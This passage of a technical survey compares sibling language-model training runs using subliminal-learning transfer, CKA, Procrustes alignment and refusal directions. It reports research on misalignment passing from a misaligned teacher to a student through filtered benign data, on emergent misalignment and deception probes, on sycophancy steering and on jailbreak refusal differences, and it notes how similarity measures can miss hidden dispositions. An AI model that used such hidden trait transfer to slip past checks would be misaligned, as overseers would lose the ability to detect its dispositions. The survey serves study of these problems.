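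Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first step near the shared start. If the teacher has moved far from that start, the student may later match its outputs through other changes that do not carry the trait.

### Transfer between sibling runs

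In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this on actual siblings, mainly 160M models from the PolyPythias suite. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and trained students on 10,000 of each teacher's number sequences. Control students trained on numbers from the untuned base model. In the table, a run is successful if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did for that pair of models.

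| What the two base models share | Successful runs | Median gain when successful (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer succeeded more often than chance in all four rows, so a shared start is not necessary. It helps a great deal in these models, though, and sharing the whole training run helps far more. When Tang and colleagues reran Pythia-160M from its original seed, transfer between the rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same initial weights and different data orders. This fits what Chang and colleagues found, that same-seed reruns do not behave identically. In 1B DataDecide models, transfer within one model was again the strongest, but sharing only the initial weights gave no detectable advantage.

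Tang and colleagues also found that the released PolyPythias models described as having new initial weights were actually trained from the original ones. This error matters to anyone using PolyPythias to separate the effects of initialization and data order.

To compare siblings A and B this way, one could make a teacher from A and train both A and B on numbers the teacher generates. If only A picks up the teacher's trait, A and B probably connect the numbers and the trait differently. This result reveals little about how A and B behave now. A teacher and its own base model are forked siblings that differ in a disposition deliberately added to the teacher, yet transfer between them is stronger than for any other pair. Two siblings can therefore pass traits to each other easily even when one refuses requests that the other complies with.

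The strength of transfer also can't be used as a distance, because it can change substantially when teacher and student swap roles. Some models are good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of sampled numbers. The preference still passed between siblings, but pairs from the same model no longer had a consistent advantage, so that version of the test couldn't even be used to identify shared ancestry.

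### How fragile the effect is

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on its rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of replies with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

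Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, likewise report that the effect is usually absent under full fine-tuning, and that constraining the weight changes or adding data strengthens it. But the effect can occur without LoRA. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer while training all the weights of Pythia-160M with plain gradient descent, though not with the more common AdamW optimizer, and the successful students became noticeably worse at ordinary language modeling. A failed transfer between two siblings is therefore weak evidence of divergence unless the same settings produce transfer within each sibling.

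Most of this evidence concerns favorite animals. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that broader misalignment can also pass from a misaligned teacher to an aligned student with the same starting model, through benign text filtered to remove misaligned content. A developer who trains one sibling on another's outputs could therefore pass on an unwanted disposition.

### Whether the training reveals or creates the difference

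Further training takes much less compute than another pretraining run, but the total grows with every seed and every type of update. Measuring small gaps takes many seeds. The gap at the 504-billion-token fork was three points with a standard deviation of 4.5, so bringing the standard error down to one point would take about 20 seeds. Tang and colleagues trained 6,000 students just for the first row of their table.

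Further training may create the difference it is meant to reveal. Part of this difference is chance, since even copies of the same model diverge a little when trained with different seeds. Researchers can measure how much by training several copies of each sibling with different seeds. If the gap between siblings is consistently larger than the gap between copies of the same sibling, its cause was present before the further training.

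That cause may not have been a disposition, though. Before DPO, the web branch did not comply with harmful requests more often than the other branch, at least on average. It was easier to train toward complying, and a model can have that property without showing it in a conversation. Testing other updates helps establish how general the property is. When Lu and colleagues replaced their AI-scored preference data with human votes from Chatbot Arena, refusal again fell more in the web branch, by 9.1 points against 6.8. Together with the arithmetic experiments, this suggests that several kinds of training could easily weaken the web branch's refusals.

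How much this fragility matters depends on whether the model will be trained further. If a developer deploys it with fixed weights, users will never see the behavior that further training would have produced. If it is a base model about to become an assistant, or an open model that anyone can fine-tune, its response to further training may matter more than the refusal rate measured before that training.

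## Representational similarity and CKA

The OLMo branches that Lu and colleagues studied refused about equally often until further training made their refusal rates diverge, so equal refusal rates don't guarantee that two models are alike internally. Another way to look for hidden differences is to compare activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a prompt. Activations can't be compared neuron by neuron, because the fifth neuron in one sibling has no particular relation to the fifth neuron in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead measures how similar the activations for different prompts are within each model, then compares those patterns of similarity between the two models.

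### How linear CKA works

To compare siblings A and B at one layer, one gives both the same n prompts and records one vector per prompt, for instance at the prompt's last token, where the model is about to begin its reply. A's vectors become the rows of a matrix X and B's the rows of a matrix Y, with one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, one computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

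Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is n times the covariance between a neuron in B and a neuron in A, so the numerator adds up squared covariances over all pairs of neurons. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to compare neural networks and explains it in terms of pairs of inputs. For each model, one takes the vectors for n prompts and makes an n-by-n table of the dot products between every two vectors. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables. It is high if the prompts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

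For example, suppose A has two neurons, and its vectors for four prompts are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). B's vectors are A's rotated by 90 degrees and doubled, which gives (0, 2), (0, −2), (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The two models' first neurons are uncorrelated, and so are their second neurons. But ‖YᵀX‖² is 32 and the denominator is √8 × √128 = 32, so CKA is 1.

### Rotation, stretching and the number of prompts

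Rotating or reflecting either model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change CKA. CKA can therefore compare independent siblings without a search for the rotation that best matches them, which an aligned loss barrier requires. Kornblith and colleagues add that if the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, rotating the activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged.

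An older family of measures, based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), also ignores stretching, which seems reasonable because the next layer could undo it. CCA finds the pair of directions, one in each model's activations, whose values correlate best, then the next best pair, and so on, and averages the correlations or their squares. However, Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that ignores stretching in this way gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. With 2,000 prompts and a layer of 2,048 neurons, CCA would typically give any two models a perfect score.

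CKA has a milder version of this problem. If both models' activations were independent random noise in 2,048 neurons, their CKA for n prompts would be about 2,048 ÷ (2,048 + n), or 0.87 for 300 prompts and 0.17 for 10,000. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, and an unbiased variant of CKA corrects for it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models became stable at about 10,000 images, which is much larger than many sets of harmful prompts.

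The main evidence for CKA was a test in which Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks from different initializations and checked whether each layer's best match in another network was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for the versions of CCA. In transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well, and one version of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA. Because the test rewards a measure for recognizing what sibling networks have in common, a measure could pass it perfectly and still miss most of the differences between them.

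### Why a weak direction barely affects the score

Suppose the activations of A and B vary along 100 shared directions, each with variance 1. Each model also has one direction of its own, with variance v, and all these directions are uncorrelated. Dividing every matrix by n, the squared norm of YᵀX is 100, because only the shared directions covary between the models. The norms of XᵀX and YᵀY are both √(100 + v²). So

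CKA = 100 ÷ (100 + v²)

If v is 1, CKA is 100/101, or 0.990, and if v is 0.1, CKA is 0.9999. Because CKA depends on the square of the variance, a direction with a tenth of the variance has a hundredth of the effect.

To compute Procrustes distance, one rotates or reflects B's activations to bring them as close as possible to A's, then measures the distance that remains. In this example, the squared distance is v ÷ (100 + v) of the two models' total variance.

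| Variance of the unshared direction | CKA | Mean squared CCA | Procrustes mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 50% |

CCA gives every direction equal weight, so weak directions count as much as strong ones, but so does noise. If each model also had 1,000 unshared directions with a variance of only 0.001, CCA would fall to 0.09, while CKA would barely change.

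A disposition that appears on rare prompts is likely to have low variance. If harmful requests shift a model's activations by 3 units along some direction but make up only 1% of the prompts, that direction's variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 9 ≈ 0.09. A sibling could lack this shift entirely, and CKA would still be above 0.999.

Siblings also seem to differ most in the weak directions, which are the principal components of activation space with low variance. Kornblith and colleagues found that two image classifiers trained from different initializations shared mainly the directions of highest variance. In the last hidden layer, they shared about ten, which is the number of classes. The weak directions can still matter for the task. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA fails a test of sensitivity to principal components, because removing the weak ones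 hardly changes CKA even when a probe's accuracy drops substantially.

### Low CKA between models that behave alike

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. A single strong direction that the models do not share lowers CKA to 0.01, even though they match on the other 100 directions. If the next layer's weights map the unshared direction to zero, it has no effect on behavior.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far such a change can lower CKA. They take a set of activations, split it into two groups and move one group a distance c in any direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and altered sets approaches

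ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (squared length of the smaller group's mean ÷ average squared length of all points) × √(effective number of dimensions)

where ρ is the smaller group's share of the points. In one test, they drew 10,000 points from each of two neighboring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11, and the measured CKA quickly fell below 0.2. Yet within each cube, no point had moved relative to any other.

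The smaller group can be a single prompt. In the 100-direction example, if one prompt out of 10,000 lands 1,000 units away from its usual position in one of the models, CKA falls to about 0.10. Anyone who finds a low CKA between siblings should therefore check whether a handful of prompts cause it.

Davari and colleagues also showed that they could make CKA take almost any value. They retrained an image classifier to imitate its original outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. Raising or lowering these similarities reduced accuracy from 85.9% to between 85.4% and 85.5%, and in another variant they made the grid of CKA values look like a Christmas tree. They manipulated single networks deliberately, and they acknowledge that some of the changes may not arise in ordinary training. Despite their nearly equal accuracy, the original and altered networks may still give different answers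 on individual images.

They also report high CKA between dissimilar networks. The early layers of a normally trained image classifier had fairly high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels, and even with those of an untrained network, although their filters looked completely different. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports that after image networks learned new classes, CKA indicated only a minor change in some of their later layers, but that change severely damaged the networks' function.

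### What CKA implies about linear readouts

Despite these problems, CKA has a precise meaning in terms of what one can read from the activations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start by assigning a target number to each prompt, such as 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. They then fit a linear readout w that makes Xw match the list of targets z as well as possible, subject to a penalty on large weights:

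maximize (1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2)‖w‖²

The solution is w = Xᵀz ÷ (nb), so the readout's values are proportional to XXᵀz. The same calculation for model B gives values proportional to YYᵀz, and the dot product of the two lists of values measures how well the readouts agree. Averaged over random targets, this agreement is proportional to ‖YᵀX‖², the numerator of CKA. Dividing it by the geometric mean of each model's average agreement with itself gives CKA.

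CKA therefore measures how similarly two models would support a linear task, averaged over every arbitrary way of assigning numbers to the prompts. It can be high even if the models support one specific task, such as refusal, very differently. In the 100-direction example, if the target is the values along A's unshared direction, the agreement between the two readouts is zero even if CKA is 0.9999.

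Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparing readouts for one chosen target may help test a specific hypothesis, though they do not try it. They also show how to find the target on which the readouts agree least, but with thousands of prompts, that target may well be a meaningless pattern.

In their analysis, a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalized activations guarantees a small average difference between readouts. But when the models differ a little along many directions, the average readout difference can be small even though the Procrustes distance is large. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter test, but it too gives little weight to a single weak direction.

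### Representations across the PolyPythias seeds

Van der Wal and colleagues also examined the activations of the PolyPythias models. They trained probes on seven language tasks, including identifying parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, and tracked the results through training. Accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 and levelled off for most tasks around step 10,000. A second measure compares how compactly a probe can encode the labels using a trained model's activations with how compactly it can do so using an untrained model's. This measure changed at about the same steps.

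The curves were very consistent across seeds, which is evidence that all the seeds learn to make about the same linguistic information available at about the same time. Van der Wal and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that the representations themselves remain similar, but two siblings could have identical curves while representing parts of speech along unrelated directions. The paper does not compare two seeds' activations directly, with CKA or any other measure. Its one geometric measure, the angle between probes from consecutive checkpoints, shows how quickly a single run is changing.

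These same siblings agreed only moderately in their multiple-choice answers, so models with similar probe accuracy can evidently behave quite differently, even on ordinary test questions.

### Nearly identical outputs from different representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can produce almost the same outputs but have dissimilar activations, even allowing for a linear transformation.

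A language model or classifier turns an input x into a vector f(x), called the embedding, and has a vector g(y), called the unembedding, for each possible output y. Its last step takes the dot product f(x)·g(y) as the logit of y, and the probability of y is proportional to the exponential of the logit. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then one model's embeddings must be an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Nielsen and colleagues restate this result from earlier work.

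Their main theorem is that this breaks down when the probabilities are only nearly the same. However small a KL divergence one asks for, there are two models at least that close whose embeddings are far from any linear match. The construction has three steps:

1. Give every output an unembedding vector of the same length ρ, pointing in its own direction, and place each input's embedding closest to the vector for its most likely output.
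2. Make a second model by swapping the outputs' directions, and move each cluster of inputs along with its output. Every input keeps the same most likely output at the same angle, but the neighboring outputs change.
3. Increase ρ. The most likely output takes nearly all the probability, so the KL between the models goes to zero while the embeddings stay where they were.

For instance, both models may be almost certain that a picture shows a cat, but the distant second choice is "dog" in one model and "spaceship" in the other. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.887 to 0.0001 nats, while the average canonical correlation between the embeddings never exceeded 0.001.

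A corollary is that if each input in a dataset has only one correct output, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss with embeddings that are far from linearly related. Ordinary text does not meet this condition, since most contexts have several plausible continuations. But the condition may hold approximately where a model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation, such as at the start of a well-trained refusal.

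The hidden difference can still be detected in the outputs, but not from the KL at normal settings. Raising the sampling temperature divides all the logits by a constant, which has the same effect as shortening the unembedding vectors. At temperature 6, the simulated pair with ρ = 18 would have the same KL as the pair with ρ = 3 (0.887 nats). If two siblings both refuse almost every time, comparing them at high temperature could therefore reveal that their second choices differ.

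Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in real training runs. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two embedding dimensions so that they could plot the embeddings directly. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

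The two models have equal loss and clearly different representations, but their outputs also differ. The KL between them was about 1.13 nats, so the difference would have been easy to detect by comparing outputs. Squeezing ten classes into two dimensions also makes it arbitrary which clusters end up as neighbors. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. It is not known whether the representations of large language models with a very low KL between them ever differ this much.

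### When similar outputs do guarantee similar representations

KL divergence does not detect the swapped neighbors because it gives little weight to improbable outputs. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance based on the variance of differences in log-probability. For each output, they take its log-probability under each model, rescale it by how much that output's log-odds vary in that model, and compute the standard deviation of the difference across inputs. They repeat this for each input across outputs and take the largest value, along with two minor terms. An output with a probability of one in a million counts as much as the most probable one. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 as the KL divergence approached zero.

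If the distance is at most ε and the embeddings have M dimensions, their dissimilarity, on a scale where 1 means no relation, is at most 2Mε. The bound is loose. For a model with 2,048 dimensions, it gives no information unless ε is below 1/4,096, and even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to apply. It also requires log-probabilities for all but one of the possible outputs, and it covers only the final layer.

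Similar representations don't guarantee similar outputs either. Suppose two models have the same unembedding vectors, but the second model's final embeddings are twice as long. CKA between their final embeddings is 1, because it ignores scale. If the first model's logit for opening with a refusal is 1 above its logit for complying, it refuses 73% of the time, while the second model refuses 88% of the time. Models with matching representations at earlier layers can differ even more in behavior. Two siblings may represent a request as harmful in exactly the same way, but the later layers of only one may turn that into a refusal.

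### Choosing prompts and directions

The simplest way to make CKA more sensitive to a disposition is to choose prompts that bring it out. In the earlier example, harmful requests shifted activations by 3 units along one direction but made up only 1% of the prompts. If they make up half, the variance along that direction rises to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. If the rest of the activations vary as before and the models do not share the direction, CKA falls from above 0.999 to 0.95.

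Mixing harmful and harmless prompts can hide disagreement between siblings within each group, because almost any two siblings will separate the groups. Suppose each model gives every prompt a harmfulness score, averaging 2 for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Even if the two models' scores are unrelated within each group, they correlate at 0.8 overall. Comparing the models separately on harmful prompts avoids this problem, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists a class-conditional version among the refinements of CKA.

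A second option is to discard most of the activation space. One could use one set of prompts to find the direction in each model that best separates refused from answered prompts, then compare only the scores along those directions on new prompts. With a single direction per model, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of scores, which outsiders can interpret easily. Chang and colleagues found that part of the difference between their sibling models corresponds to a single direction, which suggests that such a narrow comparison could work.

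CKA can also use a kernel that depends mainly on each prompt's nearest neighbors instead of the dot product. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that these local versions are more sensitive to the particular inputs. But the most local version needed 30,000 images to become stable, and Davari and colleagues warn that it may capture only trivial relationships.

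No one seems to have tested these repairs on dispositions in sibling language models. The nearest evidence comes from image networks. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) computed CKA on specially constructed inputs that one network represents in the same way as ordinary test images. The results could differ considerably from a measure of whether the networks' layers work together, so choosing inputs carefully does not by itself make CKA a guide to function. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reviewed earlier comparisons and also found that no representational measure consistently tracked function best.

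These scores also need a baseline. A CKA of 0.95 between independent siblings on harmful prompts could be alarming if post-training twins score 0.999 on the same prompts, but unremarkable if they also score 0.95. Even a perfect match along the refusal direction would not show whether both models use that direction to decide how to reply, because comparing activations involves no intervention on either model.

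## Carrying probes and steering vectors from one run to another

CKA compares all of a layer's activations at once, so a disposition that occupies one weak direction hardly affects the score. A narrower test is to find the direction associated with a disposition such as refusal in sibling A's activations, then check whether that direction also detects or changes refusal in sibling B.

### Building and using a direction

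Suppose we have a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. We record a model's activations on each instruction at one layer and token position, average them within each set, and subtract:

d = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

This is a difference-of-means direction. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector u. When u is used as a probe, each new activation h gets the score u·h, called the projection of h onto u. To steer the model's behavior with u, we replace h with h + cu while the model writes its reply, where c sets the strength and sign of the change.

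The best direction for probing may be poor for steering, and vice versa. Suppose the average activations of the harmless and harmful sets differ by 2 units along one axis and 1 unit along another. Within each set, activations have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The difference of means is (2, 1), and the sets' average scores along it are 1.24 standard deviations apart. A probe that divides each difference by the variance along that axis has the direction (0.5, 4), which separates the averages by 2.24 standard deviations. But this probe gives little weight to the first axis, where most of the shift from harmless to harmful lies.

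In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions between these two extremes in three chat models from different families. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment reached 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89. For steering toward true answers, however, the best probe had just 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means when both were applied at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

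### Raw and aligned transfer

In raw transfer, we use run A's direction in run B unchanged, which tests whether the two runs share coordinates. Suppose A represents refusal along its first axis and B along its second. A's direction (1, 0) then has a cosine of 0 with B's direction (0, 1), and adding A's direction to B's activations will change something other than refusal.

In aligned transfer, we first fit a map between the two activation spaces, which tests whether the runs share content in different coordinates. The usual map is a Procrustes rotation. Let the rows of X and Y be A's and B's activations on the same inputs, after subtracting each column's mean. The rotation is

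R = the orthogonal matrix that minimizes ‖XR − Y‖

The map from A to B is R = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. A's direction u, written as a row, becomes uR in B. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that the method requires paired inputs and equal numbers of dimensions. Siblings meet both conditions because they have the same architecture and can process the same prompts.

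A rotation preserves the angle between any two directions. A less restricted linear map would fit the activations more closely, but it could also distort them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares these maps on language models that were each trained on a single language. Searching one model's activations for the counterpart of a text in another language succeeded 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% of the time after one rotation. More flexible maps had a lower squared error but found the right counterpart less often.

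Probes and steering vectors transform the same way under a rotation, but differently under other linear maps. Suppose B's activations equal A's except that values along the first axis are doubled. A's steering vector (1, 1) should become (2, 1) in B, because the same change is now twice as large along that axis. A's probe (1, 1) should become (0.5, 1), because halving the weight on the doubled values keeps the score the same. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use the map from A to B for steering vectors, and the transpose of the map from B to A for probes.

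### Refusal directions across pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues computed refusal directions for twelve 1B models, made by pretraining three times on one data recipe and post-training each result with four seeds. Directions from models that shared a pretraining run had a mean cosine of 0.947. Between models from different pretraining runs, the mean was −0.021, and every pair was within 0.046 of zero. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so directions from different pretraining runs matched no better than chance.

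After a Procrustes rotation, a direction from another run affected refusal on average 90% as much as the model's own direction did, compared with 0% without the rotation.

Raw transfer therefore separates twins from independent siblings perfectly, but only because twins get their coordinates from the same base model. It would fail between two independent siblings even if they refused exactly the same requests. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports the same failure between different models, where correlations between unaligned empathy probes ranged from only −0.06 to 0.18.

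In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) measured how far apart the coordinates of independent siblings are by fitting a rotation R between pairs of nine Pythia-70m seeds. McCann then computed ‖R − I‖, the distance of each rotation from the identity matrix I, which leaves every direction in place. The average between seeds was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions gives about √(2 × 512) = 32.00. Some of that apparent randomness may come from the fitting, because the data hardly constrain R along directions in which the activations barely vary. Still, the rotations show no visible sign of shared coordinates.

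McCann also built three difference-of-means vectors in one seed, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them to the other seeds without rotating them. They changed the other seeds' next-token predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's, measured by KL divergence. Because KL divergence is never negative, this result can't show the direction of the effect, though McCann calls the transfer "inverted" and suggests that the effect changes sign.

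Chang and colleagues did not see this with refusal, where unrotated directions from another run changed compliance with plainly worded harmful requests by at most 1.8 percentage points. The two findings are compatible, because McCann added vectors and counted any change in the predictions, while Chang and colleagues removed a direction from the activations and counted only refusals. Adding a vector that has no particular meaning in the receiving model could scramble its predictions without changing its refusal rate. The models also differed, with one study using 70M base models and the other 1B chat models.

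### Checkpoints and forked siblings

Forked siblings start with the same coordinates, so how long raw transfer keeps working depends on how fast coordinates drift during training. McCann fitted a rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one 70M run and found ‖R − I‖ = 16.81, about half the value for separate seeds. One can convert this to a cosine. Averaged over all directions, the cosine between a direction and its rotated copy is

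1 − ‖R − I‖² ÷ (2 × 512) = 1 − 282.6 ÷ 1,024 = 0.72

The same formula gives approximately 0 for separate seeds, so this run's coordinates moved noticeably over almost all of training but remained recognizable. This result comes from a single pair of checkpoints at one layer.

A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations when it writes replies that show a trait and when it writes replies that show the opposite. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humor from successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, then added them to the finished chat model without rotating them. Some vectors from as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining made the chat model express the trait more, and vectors from later checkpoints had a larger effect.

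The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions that is about 19 times the typical cosine between random directions. Adding a large enough multiple of an early vector still moves the model's activations a fair way along the final one. Raw transfer can therefore succeed between checkpoints even when their directions look rather different.

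Refusal seems to change more than these traits do. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tracked a weak early refusal direction through the last stage of OLMo-3's pretraining. The direction was stable by then, but its cosine with the finished chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so post-training apparently built most of the final direction anew. Estimation noise can't explain the low cosines, because directions computed from separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly. General coordinate drift is also unlikely to explain them, since the paper's directions for moral content kept a similarity of 0.757 through the same post-training.

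When two siblings share coordinates, a raw transfer can work, so a failed one is informative. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in which removing one direction cut a fine-tuned model's misaligned replies from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction also eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on other data.

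A direction found in one run does not always work in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. Removing the code model's misalignment direction from the medical model made the medical model more misaligned, while removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned. The two models' misalignment evidently depended on different directions.

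### Transfer between model families

Aligned transfer also works between models that have much less in common than siblings do, so its success does not show that two models are closely related. Chang and colleagues mention that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used a fitted map to carry refusal between two sizes of model. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors transferred with a Procrustes rotation scored only 5.6 points below the receiving model's own vectors on a measure of how faithfully they steered.

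Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows each transferred direction's performance as a share of what the receiving model's own direction achieved. For AUROC, this is the share of the improvement over 0.5, the chance level.

| Direction | Carried probe | Carried steering vector |
|---|---|---|
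| Truthfulness and sentiment | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| "I don't know the answer" | 89–96% | 30–79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment, the steering vector lost more than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this gap is an artifact, because AUROC understates losses near its maximum of 1. On a scale without a maximum, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their original performance and lost less than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand. The maps also fitted the test texts less well than the neutral text used to train them, which may account for part of the steering loss. These models may therefore be more alike in how they represent a concept than in how it affects their behavior, but the evidence is suggestive at best.

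Probes and steering vectors for dispositions can also transfer. *Rift* (2026) trained deception probes on one model family and tested them on another, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.98 across the six pairs of families. It used relative codes, which usually means describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, so that the description doesn't depend on either model's coordinate system. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) carried a sycophancy vector from one architecture to another and gives examples in which both steered models flatter the user.

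Models from different families share such directions, so successful aligned transfer between two siblings is weak evidence that they behave alike. For example, Llama and Qwen can both have a usable truthfulness direction and still give deceptive answers in different situations.

### Different refusals along a shared direction

A more revealing comparison requires no map. Chang and colleagues projected the same jailbreak prompts onto each model's own refusal direction. In all twelve models, prompts with higher projections tended to get more refusals. They then checked whether, for two siblings, the one with the higher projection on a given prompt was also the one that refused it more often:

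link = −1 × correlation, over prompts, between (projection in A − projection in B) and (non-refusal rate of A − non-refusal rate of B)

The link between differences in projection and differences in refusal is 1 if the first predict the second perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Across 72 pairs of independent siblings from 24 data recipes, the noise-corrected link was 0.575 at layer 13 of 16 (counting from 0) on the last token before the reply, and 0.306 at layer 11 one token earlier.

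Picking the best layer does not fully explain the higher figure. Chang and colleagues chose layer 13 by scanning every layer on the twelve models, then tested it on the 24 other recipes, where the link was at least 0.5 in 21 of them. The link was slightly lower in 300M models, at 0.492. In 150M models, which have only 12 layers, it never exceeded 0.34. They also considered whether the projection merely predicts the word the model is about to write. An estimate of that word choice, computed from the same activations, had a link of only 0.349, and controlling for it left the projection's link at 0.528.

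Two runs can thus have refusal directions that work in each other after a rotation and still refuse different prompts, because they place the same prompt at different points along the direction. The correlation of 0.575 means that differences in projection account for about a third (0.575² = 0.33) of the variation in how much more one sibling refuses than the other. Projections are therefore a quick way to find prompts worth testing, but they can't replace sampled replies.

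The layer and position where the siblings' projections diverged most had almost nothing to do with which prompts they refused, so the size of the divergence alone would have been a poor guide for choosing where to measure. At eight combinations of layer and position, the projections of post-training twins correlated much better than those of independent siblings, by 0.57 to 0.86, yet the link to refusal was at most 0.08.

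Chang and colleagues then tested whether the projection at layer 13 influences refusal or only accompanies it. They took a model M and an independent sibling O, and expressed each model's projections in standard deviations from its own mean. While M wrote its replies, they shifted its activations along M's refusal direction by the difference between O's value and M's on that prompt. O's direction played no part in the edit, so no rotation was necessary. To measure the result, they compared refusal profiles:

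closure = (correlation of edited M with O − correlation of M with O) ÷ (correlation of M with its twin − correlation of M with O)

For example, if M correlates at 0.82 with O and at 0.984 with its own twin, an edit that raises its correlation with O to 0.90 has a closure of 0.08 ÷ 0.164 = 0.49. Over twelve pairings of M and O, the average closure was 0.492, ranging from 0.395 to 0.622, so one number per prompt accounted for about half of the difference between two runs' refusal profiles. The edit changed which jailbreaks worked with little effect on the total number, as M's average compliance rate moved by at most 1.4 percentage points.

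Giving M the values that O had on other prompts moved M's profile further from O's, with a closure of −1.23. The same exchange at layer 11 had almost no effect on average (0.03). Nobody yet knows what accounts for the other half of the difference. The experiment covers only 1B models from a single data recipe.

### How transfer tests mislead

The rotation between two runs may be fitted partly on inputs unrelated to the disposition. Chang and colleagues fitted theirs on 12,691 pairs of activations, about half of which came from the chat template, the fixed formatting text that surrounds every user message. When they left those tokens out, the cosine between the rotated direction and the receiving model's own direction fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30 for the models built on one of the three pretraining runs. Including the template is reasonable because these models' refusal directions lie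 there, but much of the apparent match then reflects how the two runs process formatting that every prompt shares.

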